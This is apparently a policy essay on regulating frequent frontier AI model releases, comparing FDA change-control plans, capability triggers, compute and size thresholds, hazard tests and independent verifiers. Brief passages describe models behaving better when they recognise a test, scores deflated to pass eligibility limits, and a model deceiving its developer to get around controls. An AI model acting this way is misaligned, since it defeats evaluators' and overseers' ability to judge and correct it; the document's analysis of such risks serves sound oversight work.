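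The most detailed recent objection concerns Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that each new model is usually moderately more capable than the last, and Anthropic then judges whether it crosses a threshold. He thinks most of these judgments have been good and agrees with the one on biological weapons, but he rejects Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 stayed below the threshold for automated research. In the spring, Anthropic had described that threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3.

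Mowshowitz also objects that no outsider knows what biology result would have triggered the higher threshold. "The frog continues to boil," he writes, though he doubts this step was the one that mattered. His objection is hard to answer without a numerical cutoff set in advance.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The FDA has a procedure for devices that manufacturers expect to keep changing. Since December 2022, a manufacturer has been able to include a predetermined change control plan in its application for a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission.

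The FDA's guidance for AI devices calls for a plan in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, including the results each must achieve, and assesses their risks, individually and together. A company whose software finds lung nodules might plan to retrain it every quarter on new scans. The plan could require each version to find at least 92% of the nodules in a set of scans reserved for testing, with no more than one false alarm per scan. If a version found only 91%, the company could not release it under the plan.

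Like the SEC's old orders for exchange-traded funds, a plan works as a generic standard for one applicant's later releases.

A plan can cover only changes that preserve the device's intended use and, for a device cleared through 510(k), keep it substantially equivalent to its predicate. A manufacturer that wants to change the testing method generally has to go back to the FDA. The law also allows only the version that the FDA itself cleared or approved to serve as a predicate, so a series of unreviewed updates made under a plan can't become the starting point for another product.

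Only about one in six of the AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had a plan. One likely reason is that manufacturers can already make many minor software changes without a submission, so the extra paperwork is worthwhile only for those that expect to make larger changes.

For Heron, a plan might allow new system instructions, tools from an agreed list and monthly retraining if each version passed the same hazard tests. It could exclude releasing the weights or loosening the safeguards. Larch could tighten safeguards at once and tell the regulator afterwards. Similarly, the FDA lets manufacturers of devices with premarket approval (PMA) introduce some safety improvements before it finishes reviewing them.

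The limit on intended use would restrict Heron much less, however, because people use it for thousands of tasks, whereas software that reads lung scans has only one. Larch also can't predict very well what more training will do. The lung-scan company knows that retraining will make its software somewhat better or worse at finding nodules, but Larch may find that a version trained to write better code has also become better at breaking into networks. A plan for a frontier model would have to limit both the types of change allowed and their measured results.

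### A fixed point of comparison

One such limit is a ceiling on how far capability can rise before the next full review. Suppose officials fully review Heron, and each update is then 1.3 times as capable as the one before. Each update would represent about six weeks of progress at METR's estimated rate of doubling every 3.6 months. If a new review is due only when a model is twice as capable as its predecessor, none of these updates would trigger one. Yet after 12 updates, Heron would be 1.3^12, or about 23, times as capable as the version officials reviewed.

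Now suppose the rule compares each update with the last fully reviewed version. The first update is 1.3 times as capable as that version, and the second is 1.69 times as capable. The third is about 2.2 times as capable (1.3^3), which triggers a review. If it passes, it becomes the new baseline, and the next review comes at the sixth update.

In general, if each update multiplies capability by g and the trigger is T, the review comes at the first whole number n for which

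g^n ≥ T, or n ≥ ln T / ln g

| Growth per update | Trigger of 1.5 times | Trigger of 2 times | Trigger of 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5th update | 8th | 15th |
| 1.2 | 3rd | 4th | 8th |
| 1.3 | 2nd | 3rd | 6th |
| 1.5 | 1st | 2nd | 4th |

The choice of T also determines the regulator's workload. If three leading developers each doubled their models' capability every 3.6 months, a twofold trigger would produce at most 10 reviews a year. By the queueing formula used earlier, an office able to handle 12 a year would then take an average of half a year per model. A fourfold trigger would produce at most five reviews a year and cut the average to about seven weeks, but products could drift twice as far before their next review.

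Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a trigger of this kind. It required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last model to receive one. It defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) in areas relevant to risk. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered an assessment. The 2026 system cards use the phrase "significantly more capable" without giving a number. The looser phrase lets the company use judgment when its tests are misleading, but it makes the decision much harder for outsiders to check.

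A regulator may soon need such a measure for another purpose. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. Officials can't enforce such a limit without first choosing a starting point and a scale for measuring growth.

### Twice as capable at what?

The arithmetic works only if someone can measure capability on a scale where "twice" has a meaning, and benchmark percentages aren't such a scale. If Heron starts at 60%, three 1.3-fold improvements would take it to 132%. A rise from 90% to 95% looks small even though it halves the errors. METR's time horizons have no fixed ceiling, but Fithian's reanalysis showed that equal multiples don't represent equal advances.

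Different measures of the same ability can also give conflicting results. Mowshowitz quotes results from an exercise in which teams of biologists worked with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. The newer figure is 1.8 times the older one, just short of a twofold trigger. But on the graders' scale for feasibility, no report from any model had scored above 3 out of 10. A regulator would have to choose between the two measures before seeing the results, because choosing afterward would amount to choosing the outcome.

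Capabilities also rise unevenly. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 in biology but was well behind it at exploiting software flaws, so an average could hide a jump in one dangerous skill. Separate triggers for each hazard would catch the jump but cause more false alarms. With five hazards and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, an unchanged model would trigger an unnecessary review 23% of the time if the errors were independent.

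Measurement error does less damage when each version is compared with a fixed baseline than when comparisons between successive versions are multiplied together. Suppose each measured ratio could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.3. With a fixed baseline, Heron's review would come at the second, third or fourth update. If Larch instead multiplied three successive comparisons, each too low by that factor, it would conclude that Heron had not improved at all. To use a fixed baseline, the regulator would have to keep that version and run it through every new test, because scores from different tests aren't comparable. Larch would also have to test both versions at the highest reasoning budget and with the most powerful tools it sells, and have no chance to understate the newer version's score.

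A relative trigger also can't show whether a model has become dangerous. If Heron scored 45 on a hacking test at its last full review and the regulator considers a score of 50 dangerous, an update only 1.2 times as capable would score 54 without coming near the twofold trigger. The regulator would therefore also need fixed limits for particular hazards.

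## Which eligibility criteria are hard to game?

A fixed hazard limit protects the public only if developers have to make their models safer to meet it. The SEC's 40% criterion gave fund issuers an easy way to qualify, and frontier developers have more money and better engineers than most fund issuers. A developer doesn't have to be dishonest to game a limit. If Larch's managers tell a team to get Heron below 50 on a hacking test, the team will try whatever lowers the score.

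Four questions help in judging a criterion:

1. How closely does it track risk?
2. What does it cost to fake, in money, lost sales or a weaker model?
3. Can an outsider verify it without taking the developer's word?
4. Must it hold continuously, or only when the product enters the market?

A criterion's strength in one respect doesn't make up for its weakness in another. For example, a regulator can easily verify a developer's postal address but learns nothing about risk from it.

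### Training compute

The most common criterion in current law is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk above 10^25 operations. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26, as does the July text of the FRONTIER Act. These laws use the threshold to decide which models carry extra duties, and a generic standard could similarly use one to send every model above it to individual review.

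Compute is an attractive criterion because a developer knows the figure before launch and nobody has to run a dangerous test. For years it also predicted a model's capability fairly well, but it now does so much less reliably. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed to a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training, and called it bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models.

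Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training one model with more than 10^26 operations, but its duties mostly concern "frontier models", meaning those above that threshold. It would owe no transparency report on a new model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to suspend a frontier model wouldn't normally cover that model either. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its main models anyway, but a competitor could do only what the law requires.

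Nobody has to game the threshold for this to happen. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to match a given 10^26 model after t years is

10^26 / 6^t

After one year it is about 1.7 × 10^25. It drops below the EU's threshold after ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months.

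A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger would therefore have to fall quickly. Under the July text, the official in charge can only raise it, and must take algorithmic efficiency into account, even though efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. One argument for allowing only increases is that a threshold that fell sixfold a year would soon bring universities and small companies under rules written for a few giants. But if the regulator is worried about help with a biological weapon, that help is just as dangerous when it takes less compute to produce.

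Gaming a compute threshold is easy for developers who are just above it. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could cut it by 10% and fall below the threshold. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, about three weeks of progress would make up for the lost compute. A developer could also have a large model write the training material for a smaller one, a form of distillation. Under the EU's Act, computation used to generate such material counts towards the total. The July text counts the original training run and later modifications, but doesn't mention generated data. Both texts count fine-tuning, so splitting training into stages wouldn't help.

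Outsiders can check compute with some effort, because chips leave purchase records, electricity bills and logs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every workload with the chip-hours it used. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have reason to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. The scheme is meant to measure how a company divides its compute among activities, so the error for a single training run might be different. An error of 6% would matter only for models close to the compute threshold, but a developer trying to avoid review would keep its models close to it.

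Loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, could supplement compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects gains in efficiency. But Kaplan notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A developer could stay within a loss limit and add dangerous skills afterwards.

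### Developer size

The FRONTIER Act's July text, which Trahan has since revised, combines the compute threshold with company size. It adds up figures for the developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports, incident reports |
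| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an IVO |

The June 2026 draft used a single test, revenue above $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale could therefore have trained frontier models without the main duties. The July text partly fixes this by imposing basic duties on anyone who crosses the compute threshold. But a company reaches the higher tiers only if it passes both the revenue and the spending tests, so a laboratory that spent $12 billion and sold nothing would still not need a safety framework or an audit.

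Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the general case for regulating companies in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Much of the risk comes from how a company behaves, including how it protects its weights and what it does with models it never releases, and a single model's properties don't capture this behavior. Regulating by company also avoids arguments over whether an update is a new model. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, stressed the benefit to small firms, saying in a statement from the Office of Representative Obernolte that companies without substantial AI spending could build products instead of dealing with federal paperwork.

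Size is fairly easy to verify. Companies already have accountants, and the July text counts spending however a company books it. A rolling total that the company recalculates every month is also hard to manipulate by delaying one invoice.

Companies do respond to size thresholds, though. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found unusually many French firms just below the 50-employee threshold at which a set of labour rules takes effect. Later French research suggested that this was partly because firms under-reported their staff. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) found that US banks bunched below asset thresholds in the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) found similar bunching among listed companies, whose disclosure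 duties grow once the shares held by outside investors pass a certain value.

This evidence applies mostly to the middle of the AI industry. A company that wants to lead can't keep its spending under $10 billion over three years without giving up the lead. But a company with $9 billion in spending and a capable model could stay under that threshold by limiting its spending or by paying a partner it doesn't control to do some of the training.

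A company's size is a poor guide to the risk of a particular model. Larch may release a harmless translation model, while a ten-person company removes the safeguards from another developer's open-weight model. Size works better for deciding which companies need supervision than for deciding whether Heron may use the generic route.

### Capability scores

Testing what a model can do measures the danger more directly. A Senate bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) defines a frontier model without mentioning compute, as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Including modification matters because users can remove a model's refusals. The definition still needs a test to determine what counts as high performance.

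Eligibility for a lighter approval route often depends on a low test score, so developers can gain by deflating scores, although people usually worry about inflated ones. If a model must score below 50 on a hacking test, its developer gains by showing it at its weakest. If the model must also refuse 95% of dangerous requests, the developer gains by training it on requests like those in the test. The model could then refuse the published questions but answer them when they are reworded.

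The test setup can change a result as much as the model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a setup adapted for the company's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. With a limit of 80%, the choice of setup would decide whether the model qualified. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* accounts for this effect by making separate forecasts for agents with basic and with optimised tools and prompts. An attacker will use whichever setup works best, so a hazard test should too. The regulator has to write that into the criterion, because a developer hoping for a low score has no reason to look for better prompts.

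Published tests are the easiest to train for, and publishing detailed questions about weapons could help an attacker. But publication also lets Larch prepare properly and lets critics check that the test makes sense. Secret tests, like the classified benchmark under Order 14409, prevent direct training on the questions, but outsiders can't spot a bad question and Larch can't easily contest a result it can't examine.

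A rotating test is a reasonable compromise for most hazards. The regulator publishes what the test covers, how it scores answers and what the limit is, then draws fresh questions for each model and retires them after use. This costs more because specialists must keep writing questions and make sure that each set is about as hard as the last.

Even a secret test leaks if developers can take it repeatedly. Suppose a model that ought to fail has a one-in-ten chance of passing by luck. If Larch can submit it k times, or submit k slightly different versions, the chance of at least one pass is

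1 − 0.9^k

which is 41% for five tries. Counting every attempt, and treating the worst result as the relevant one, removes most of this advantage. Larch would also have to declare versions that it tested privately and set aside.

Models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use and behave better during the test, even if the developer didn't intend it. The score then reflects how the model behaves when its input looks like a test, but the regulator needs to know how it behaves in ordinary use. More realistic tests help to some extent. Comparing test results with records of ordinary use also helps, but this is possible only once people are using the model.

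Tests also become less useful as models improve. Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. Once every new model scores near the maximum, the test can't show that any of them is safe enough. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that developers justify releases partly by using tests to set an upper limit on risk, and suggests testing models on unsolved problems, whose answers no model can have memorised. But this idea suits mathematics better than biological weapons, where a regulator would not want to commission a solution.

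Results from simulated attacks are harder to fake than scores on question banks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes trials in which novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps in a biological attack, some with the model and some without, to measure how much more often those with the model succeed. The result bears directly on the danger, and memorised answers won't change it much. However, such trials need volunteers, laboratories and weeks of work, and chance can hide a real effect when the groups are small. A developer could still game the trial by supplying a weakened model or giving the volunteers poor instructions.

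Scores that only the developer can calculate are weak criteria, even if the underlying tests are good. Anthropic keeps its own version of an overall capability index that the research group Epoch AI built on Ho and colleagues' method. According to the notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. That may make it a better research tool, but a regulator would need access to the internal tests before relying on it.

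### Deployment conditions and track record

A regulator can also ask how a developer will offer the model. Requiring Heron's weights to stay on Larch's servers closely tracks one important risk, because Larch can then still fix or withdraw the model. The condition is hard to game because outsiders can see whether Larch has published the weights. The weights could still be stolen, so the condition needs security requirements too.

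Limits on customers are easier to evade. Larch could accept a scanned letterhead as proof that a customer does security research, or sell through a reseller who asks fewer questions. An inspector can check by sampling accounts and applying for access under a false identity. Since Larch can admit a thousand more customers in an afternoon, it has to meet this criterion continuously.

Monitoring can look impressive in a written plan whether or not it works. A regulator can test it by sending planted requests that resemble misuse and counting how many Larch's systems flag. If the systems catch only 90% of such requests, the chance that they catch all of 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so a perfect result would be fairly convincing evidence that the true rate is higher. To rule out a 99% catch rate with 95% confidence, the regulator would need to see about 300 requests flagged in a row. The planted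 requests have to resemble what real attackers send, or Larch can train its classifier to recognise the tests.

A clean incident record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, although using it as a criterion rewards good behaviour. After ten releases without a serious incident, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of one per release is still 26%. The record also depends on what developers choose to notice. The July text requires reports within 72 hours on four kinds of incident, of which only one involves actual harm. The others are unauthorised access to the weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. These reports are valuable because they come before a disaster. If each one also pushed a developer towards slower approval, its staff would have a reason to decide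 that an ambiguous event didn't count.

Disqualifying developers for concealing incidents would be safer than disqualifying them for reporting incidents. Inspectors can look for concealment by comparing a developer's internal logs with the reports it filed.

Similarity to an approved model has the same weakness as medical predicates, even with the fixed baseline that limits drift. Larch would choose which features to compare, and could show that Heron 2 has the same architecture, the same data sources and nearly the same average score. Heron 2 could still be much better than the approved model at one dangerous skill. Similarity can reasonably justify not repeating tests whose results a change couldn't affect, such as a check on physical security, but it shouldn't replace a hazard test.

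### Who vouches for the result

Most of these criteria are only as reliable as the person reporting them. Self-certification is quick and costs little, and later checks with heavy penalties can keep the people reporting fairly honest.

The penalties have to be large enough to deter false statements. The July text forbids knowingly false statements in a transparency report and sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. If Heron earns $50 million a month, a single continuing violation costs Larch at most about $30 million a month, and only if somebody discovers it. The attorney general can also seek a court order to comply, which would probably worry Larch more than the fine. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that state transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework". Americans for Responsible Innovation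 (2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate in September for mandatory, independent audits and government-set standards.

Hiring an outside auditor solves only part of the problem if the developer picks and pays the auditor. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants used to choose the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment with 473 of these plants. Researchers randomly assigned auditors to about half of them. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of their readings.

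Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much random assignment alone would have achieved. Measuring smoke is simpler than judging whether a model is safe. That probably makes the auditor's independence more important for AI, since a biased judgment is harder to expose than a false reading.

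The July text takes some of these precautions. It requires large developers to hire an auditor each year, bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, and forbids payment that depends on the findings. But an auditor still has a reason to be lenient if a harsh report would end the contract.

### Licensed verifiers and the incentive to shop

The FRONTIER Act relies more on IVOs. In the July text, a very large developer hires an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a licence, the IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the benchmarks and methods it will use. It sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over a draft before officials see it. The report must describe any limits on what the IVO could examine.

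Supporters expect private verifiers to do the work better than an agency would. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), written for the June draft, calls them inherently more agile than a federal regulator. Policy Gradients also cites expertise, capacity and competition. The June draft would have required every large developer to hire a private verifier, but the July text requires this only of the top tier.

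Competition among IVOs can also make review more lenient, because each IVO brings its own methods and the common standard is loose. Under the July text, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large both are. An IVO that expects Heron to speed up cancer research by years could therefore accept a much larger chance of disaster than one that expects a somewhat better coding assistant, without breaking the rule.

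If each of three verifiers has an independent one-in-ten chance of passing a model that should fail, a developer that shops among all three raises its chance of a pass to 27%. Verifiers also know they can lose the client. There are only a handful of very large developers, so a verifier that loses one might lose a fifth of its market. Credit-rating agencies were in a similar position before 2008, when the banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities.

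The threat of losing its licence, by contrast, gives an IVO a reason to look hard for faults. Commerce must revoke the licence if models the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the IVO had identified the failure and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. That exception may also lead IVOs to list every conceivable fault as insurance. Lawsuits would add little pressure, since the July text protects licensed IVOs from liability for catastrophes unless a victim proves wilful misconduct. Licensing would depend on one new under secretary at Commerce, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises how little the Act does to establish that office.

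The most direct remedy is for the regulator to assign verifiers and pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute. Fixed terms would protect verifiers that report unfavorable findings. The US Senate voted in 2010 to have a board assign credit rating agencies in this way, but the final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. But the regulator may assign a cybersecurity firm to judge biological risks, and verifiers who get work automatically have less reason to improve. The regulator could keep some competition by giving more work to verifiers whose findings are confirmed when others repeat the tests.

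Even if developers still chose their verifiers, it would help to require them to disclose every verifier they approached and explain any change, though this is a weaker remedy. The July text already lets the government order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings. These assessments would work like the repeated readings in Gujarat if officials ordered them for a random sample rather than waiting for trouble.

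Embedded evaluators can learn things that a visiting auditor would not. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of employees, with no power to veto their reports. The company plans to bring in several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. For METR's November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers could see how much they were taking on trust even though they couldn't check the evidence.

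This arrangement exists because Anthropic agreed to it, and a company with something to hide could decline or end it. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators with developers, who couldn't refuse or choose them. People who work inside a company for years may still come to share its views. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its bank examiners had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would reduce this risk, but they would know less about each company's systems.

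### Combining criteria

A regulator can combine several criteria. Suppose it costs Larch $5 million to disguise Heron's training compute, $15 million to evade the limits on customers and $30 million to get a dangerous model past a rotating hazard test. If Heron must meet all three criteria, gaming them costs $50 million. If meeting any one is enough, gaming them costs only $5 million, and the other two criteria don't make it any harder.

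Unintentional errors also make it riskier to require any one criterion than to require all of them. If a harmful model has a 20% chance of passing each of three criteria by mistake, and the errors are independent, it has a 0.8% chance (0.2^3) of passing all three and a 49% chance (1 − 0.8^3) of passing at least one.

The low figure depends on the criteria differing from one another. Three question banks that can all be defeated by the same trick give little more protection than one. A limit on hazard scores, a condition on who holds the weights, and a test of monitoring by an assigned verifier would fail for different reasons, so a developer would have to defeat each separately.

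Requiring more criteria also turns away more harmless models. If a harmless model meets each of three independent criteria 90% of the time, it meets all three only 73% of the time. With 20 such releases a year, about five would go to individual review unnecessarily. This is tolerable if the review office has the capacity, but it is a reason to choose a few strong criteria over a long list.

Requiring developers to meet every criterion makes an approval harder to game, but it makes a duty easier to avoid. A company can stay out of the FRONTIER Act's top tier by remaining below either the revenue or the spending threshold, because the July text requires both. To make the tier hard to avoid, Congress would have to apply it to companies that meet either threshold.

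| Criterion | Tracks risk? | Cost to fake | Can an outsider verify it? | When must it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, and less each year | Low near the line | Yes, with access to records | Until training ends, and again after retraining |
| Developer size | Weakly for any one model | High for leaders, lower for mid-sized firms | Yes, from accounts | Continuously, as a rolling total |
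| Score on a published test | Fairly well at first | Low | Yes | At entry and after major updates |
| Score on a rotating test, strongest setup | Fairly well | Moderate to high | Yes, if outsiders run it | At entry and after major updates |
| Simulated threat | Well | High | Yes, but slowly | At entry and after major updates |
| Weights stay on the developer's servers | Well for the ability to withdraw a model | High | Mostly; theft is harder to see | Continuously |
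| Limits on customers | Well for misuse | Moderate | By sampling and undercover applications | Continuously |
| Monitoring for misuse | Well, if it works | Low on paper, high under planted requests | Yes, by planted requests | Continuously |
| Clean incident record | Weakly for rare disasters | Low if developers decide what to report | Only with access to logs | Continuously |
| Similarity to an approved model | Unevenly | Low if the developer picks the features | Partly | At entry, against a fixed baseline |
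| Self-certification | No better than the criterion behind it | Low unless penalties are large | Only by later checks | At entry, unless the developer must renew it |
| Verifier that the developer chooses | Depends on the verifier's judgment | Moderate, through shopping | Yes, by repeating the work | Every six months or less for IVOs in the July text |
| Verifier that the regulator assigns | Depends on the verifier's judgment | High | Yes, by repeating the work | For a fixed term |

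## Which approval structure suits frequent model releases?

Even when criteria are hard to game, a regulator must still decide which models they should apply to. A government could review every frontier model individually, approve most of them under published criteria, or let developers release models and intervene when something goes wrong.

### Individual approval

Supporters of case-by-case approval value the evidence it produces as well as the power to block a release. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A company that needs approval to sell its product will test it and record the results. Fines are a weaker incentive, because rich technology companies can budget for them. The institute therefore calls premarket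 approval "potentially the most powerful stage of regulatory intervention". It also wants developers to provide evidence of their systems' benefits, so that regulators can weigh those benefits against the risks.

The institute takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It thinks the FDA's approach works best for particular applications. For general-purpose models, it doubts that anyone can list the possible harms in advance and suggests that the way financial regulators treat systemic risk may be a better guide.

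Mark and Scher point to another version, the Federal Aviation Administration's type certification, which approves the design of an aircraft and all its parts. Under a similar system for AI, Larch would need permission before training a model above some compute threshold. During training, Larch and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and a test for each, and Larch could deploy the model once it passed every test. This would leave less to argue about at the end. It would also give the regulator a say over models that never go on sale but that someone could steal.

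### Why drug regulation is a poor fit

Carpenter and Ezell give several reasons why this kind of approval suits frontier AI badly. The difficulty of defining the product complicates both the paperwork and the evidence. The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. But an accident Heron causes when connected to one company's tools may be little evidence of how it would behave in another company's product.

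A regulator may be able to list what might go wrong but not assign probabilities to it, or it may be unable to write the list at all. More testing helps with the first problem, but much less with the second. Regulators may also assume that the worst harm on record is the worst that can happen.

A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody else. An unapproved model can still do harm if someone steals its weights, and a model from a country with looser rules can affect people everywhere. National approval therefore protects the public less well against harmful AI than against harmful drugs, unless countries agree on minimum rules.

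Follow-up after approval is a weak point even for the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. An AI regulator that approves a model in return for a promise of later tests should expect something similar unless the approval lapses when the tests aren't done.

Carpenter and Ezell stress that none of this makes approval impossible. It would become more workable if

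- researchers developed standard tests with a known link to catastrophic risk;
- regulators could see all the relevant models and test results, including for modified versions;
- the industry consisted of a few large developers, which high training costs encourage and more efficient algorithms discourage;
- owners of data centres could report large training runs that developers kept quiet;
- other countries adopted similar minimum rules.

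Regulators could start with lighter rules and learn from them, as drug regulators did. The US drug law of 1906 let the government inspect products and remove them from the market, but gave it no general veto over new drugs. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. Looser rules abroad did not lower American standards. Instead, European drug regulators eventually moved towards the American model.

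That history took more than half a century, and crises prompted much of the tightening. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that under a gradual approach, the worst AI harms might occur before regulators had learned enough to prevent them.

### Published criteria and licensed verifiers

Defenders of the FRONTIER Act think outside specialists can learn faster than a government agency. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the July text for keeping today's technical standards out of the statute. King argues that criteria written for current models will become wrong or irrelevant, and that the model itself may stop being the right thing to regulate if most of the risk comes from how customers adapt it. Verifiers can change their methods without waiting for Congress. The idea goes back at least to 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield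 and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them.

King still wants the government to measure things itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could supply methods that all verifiers share, which would make them less likely to disagree about the same results.

Generic standards have a weakness, which is that nobody can write criteria for dangers they haven't thought of. Flexible verifiers partly address this, because a verifier who becomes worried about something new can test for it the next day. But they can do so only if the criteria are left open, which gives up much of what makes a generic standard attractive. Larch can't design Heron to meet a requirement that its verifier will add next spring. King also expects developers to avoid verifiers with a reputation for being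 slow or expensive, and the most thorough verifier may well be both.

Government reviewers, like the people who write generic standards, don't know about dangers that nobody has imagined. Case-by-case review is better at finding these dangers only if the reviewer has time to explore and the freedom to follow up something odd. A hurried official with a checklist is no more likely to find a new danger than a verifier with the same checklist.

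### No gate before release

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds to Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, who said the administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only once they had been "proven safe". The article argues that officials take the blame when an approved drug hurts someone but not when patients die waiting. Its main example is propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it. It cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Delaying a general-purpose model could hold back medicine, cybersecurity and many other fields at once. Large companies can pay lawyers and wait, while startups, university laboratories and open-source developers can't. The article recommends voluntary testing, common standards, early access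 for people who defend computer networks, and a rapid response to concrete threats, instead of required approval before release.

The FDA's own decision takes up only a small part of the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug, which run from discovery to registration and include all the laboratory work and clinical trials. This weakens the article's comparison of those years with the 10 to 15 months that a model stays current. Users waiting for Heron 2 can also keep using Heron, so for a few months they lose only the new model's improvements.

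More recent evidence supports the political objection. On the day Trump signed Order 14409, Kristian Stout warned in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that classified benchmarks could favour incumbents and give future administrations too much leverage. After the events of that June, the Foundation for American Innovation complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. The Cato Institute thinks officials are especially likely to retaliate against a company whose product writes text, because they may dislike what it writes.

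Cato dislikes FDA-style approval but considers the informal process of 2026 worse, because a formal agency must at least give technical reasons and answer to Congress and critics. It asks Congress for a statutory regime limited to significant risks. The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with Cato, also wants Congress to set clear processes.

The main argument for a gate is that some harms can't be undone. A review before release is worth its cost when

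q × p × H × (1 − r) > D

where

- p is the chance that the release would lead to a serious harm;
- H is the size of that harm;
- q is the chance that the review would catch the problem;
- r is the share of the harm that someone could still prevent after release;
- D is the cost of the review and the delay.

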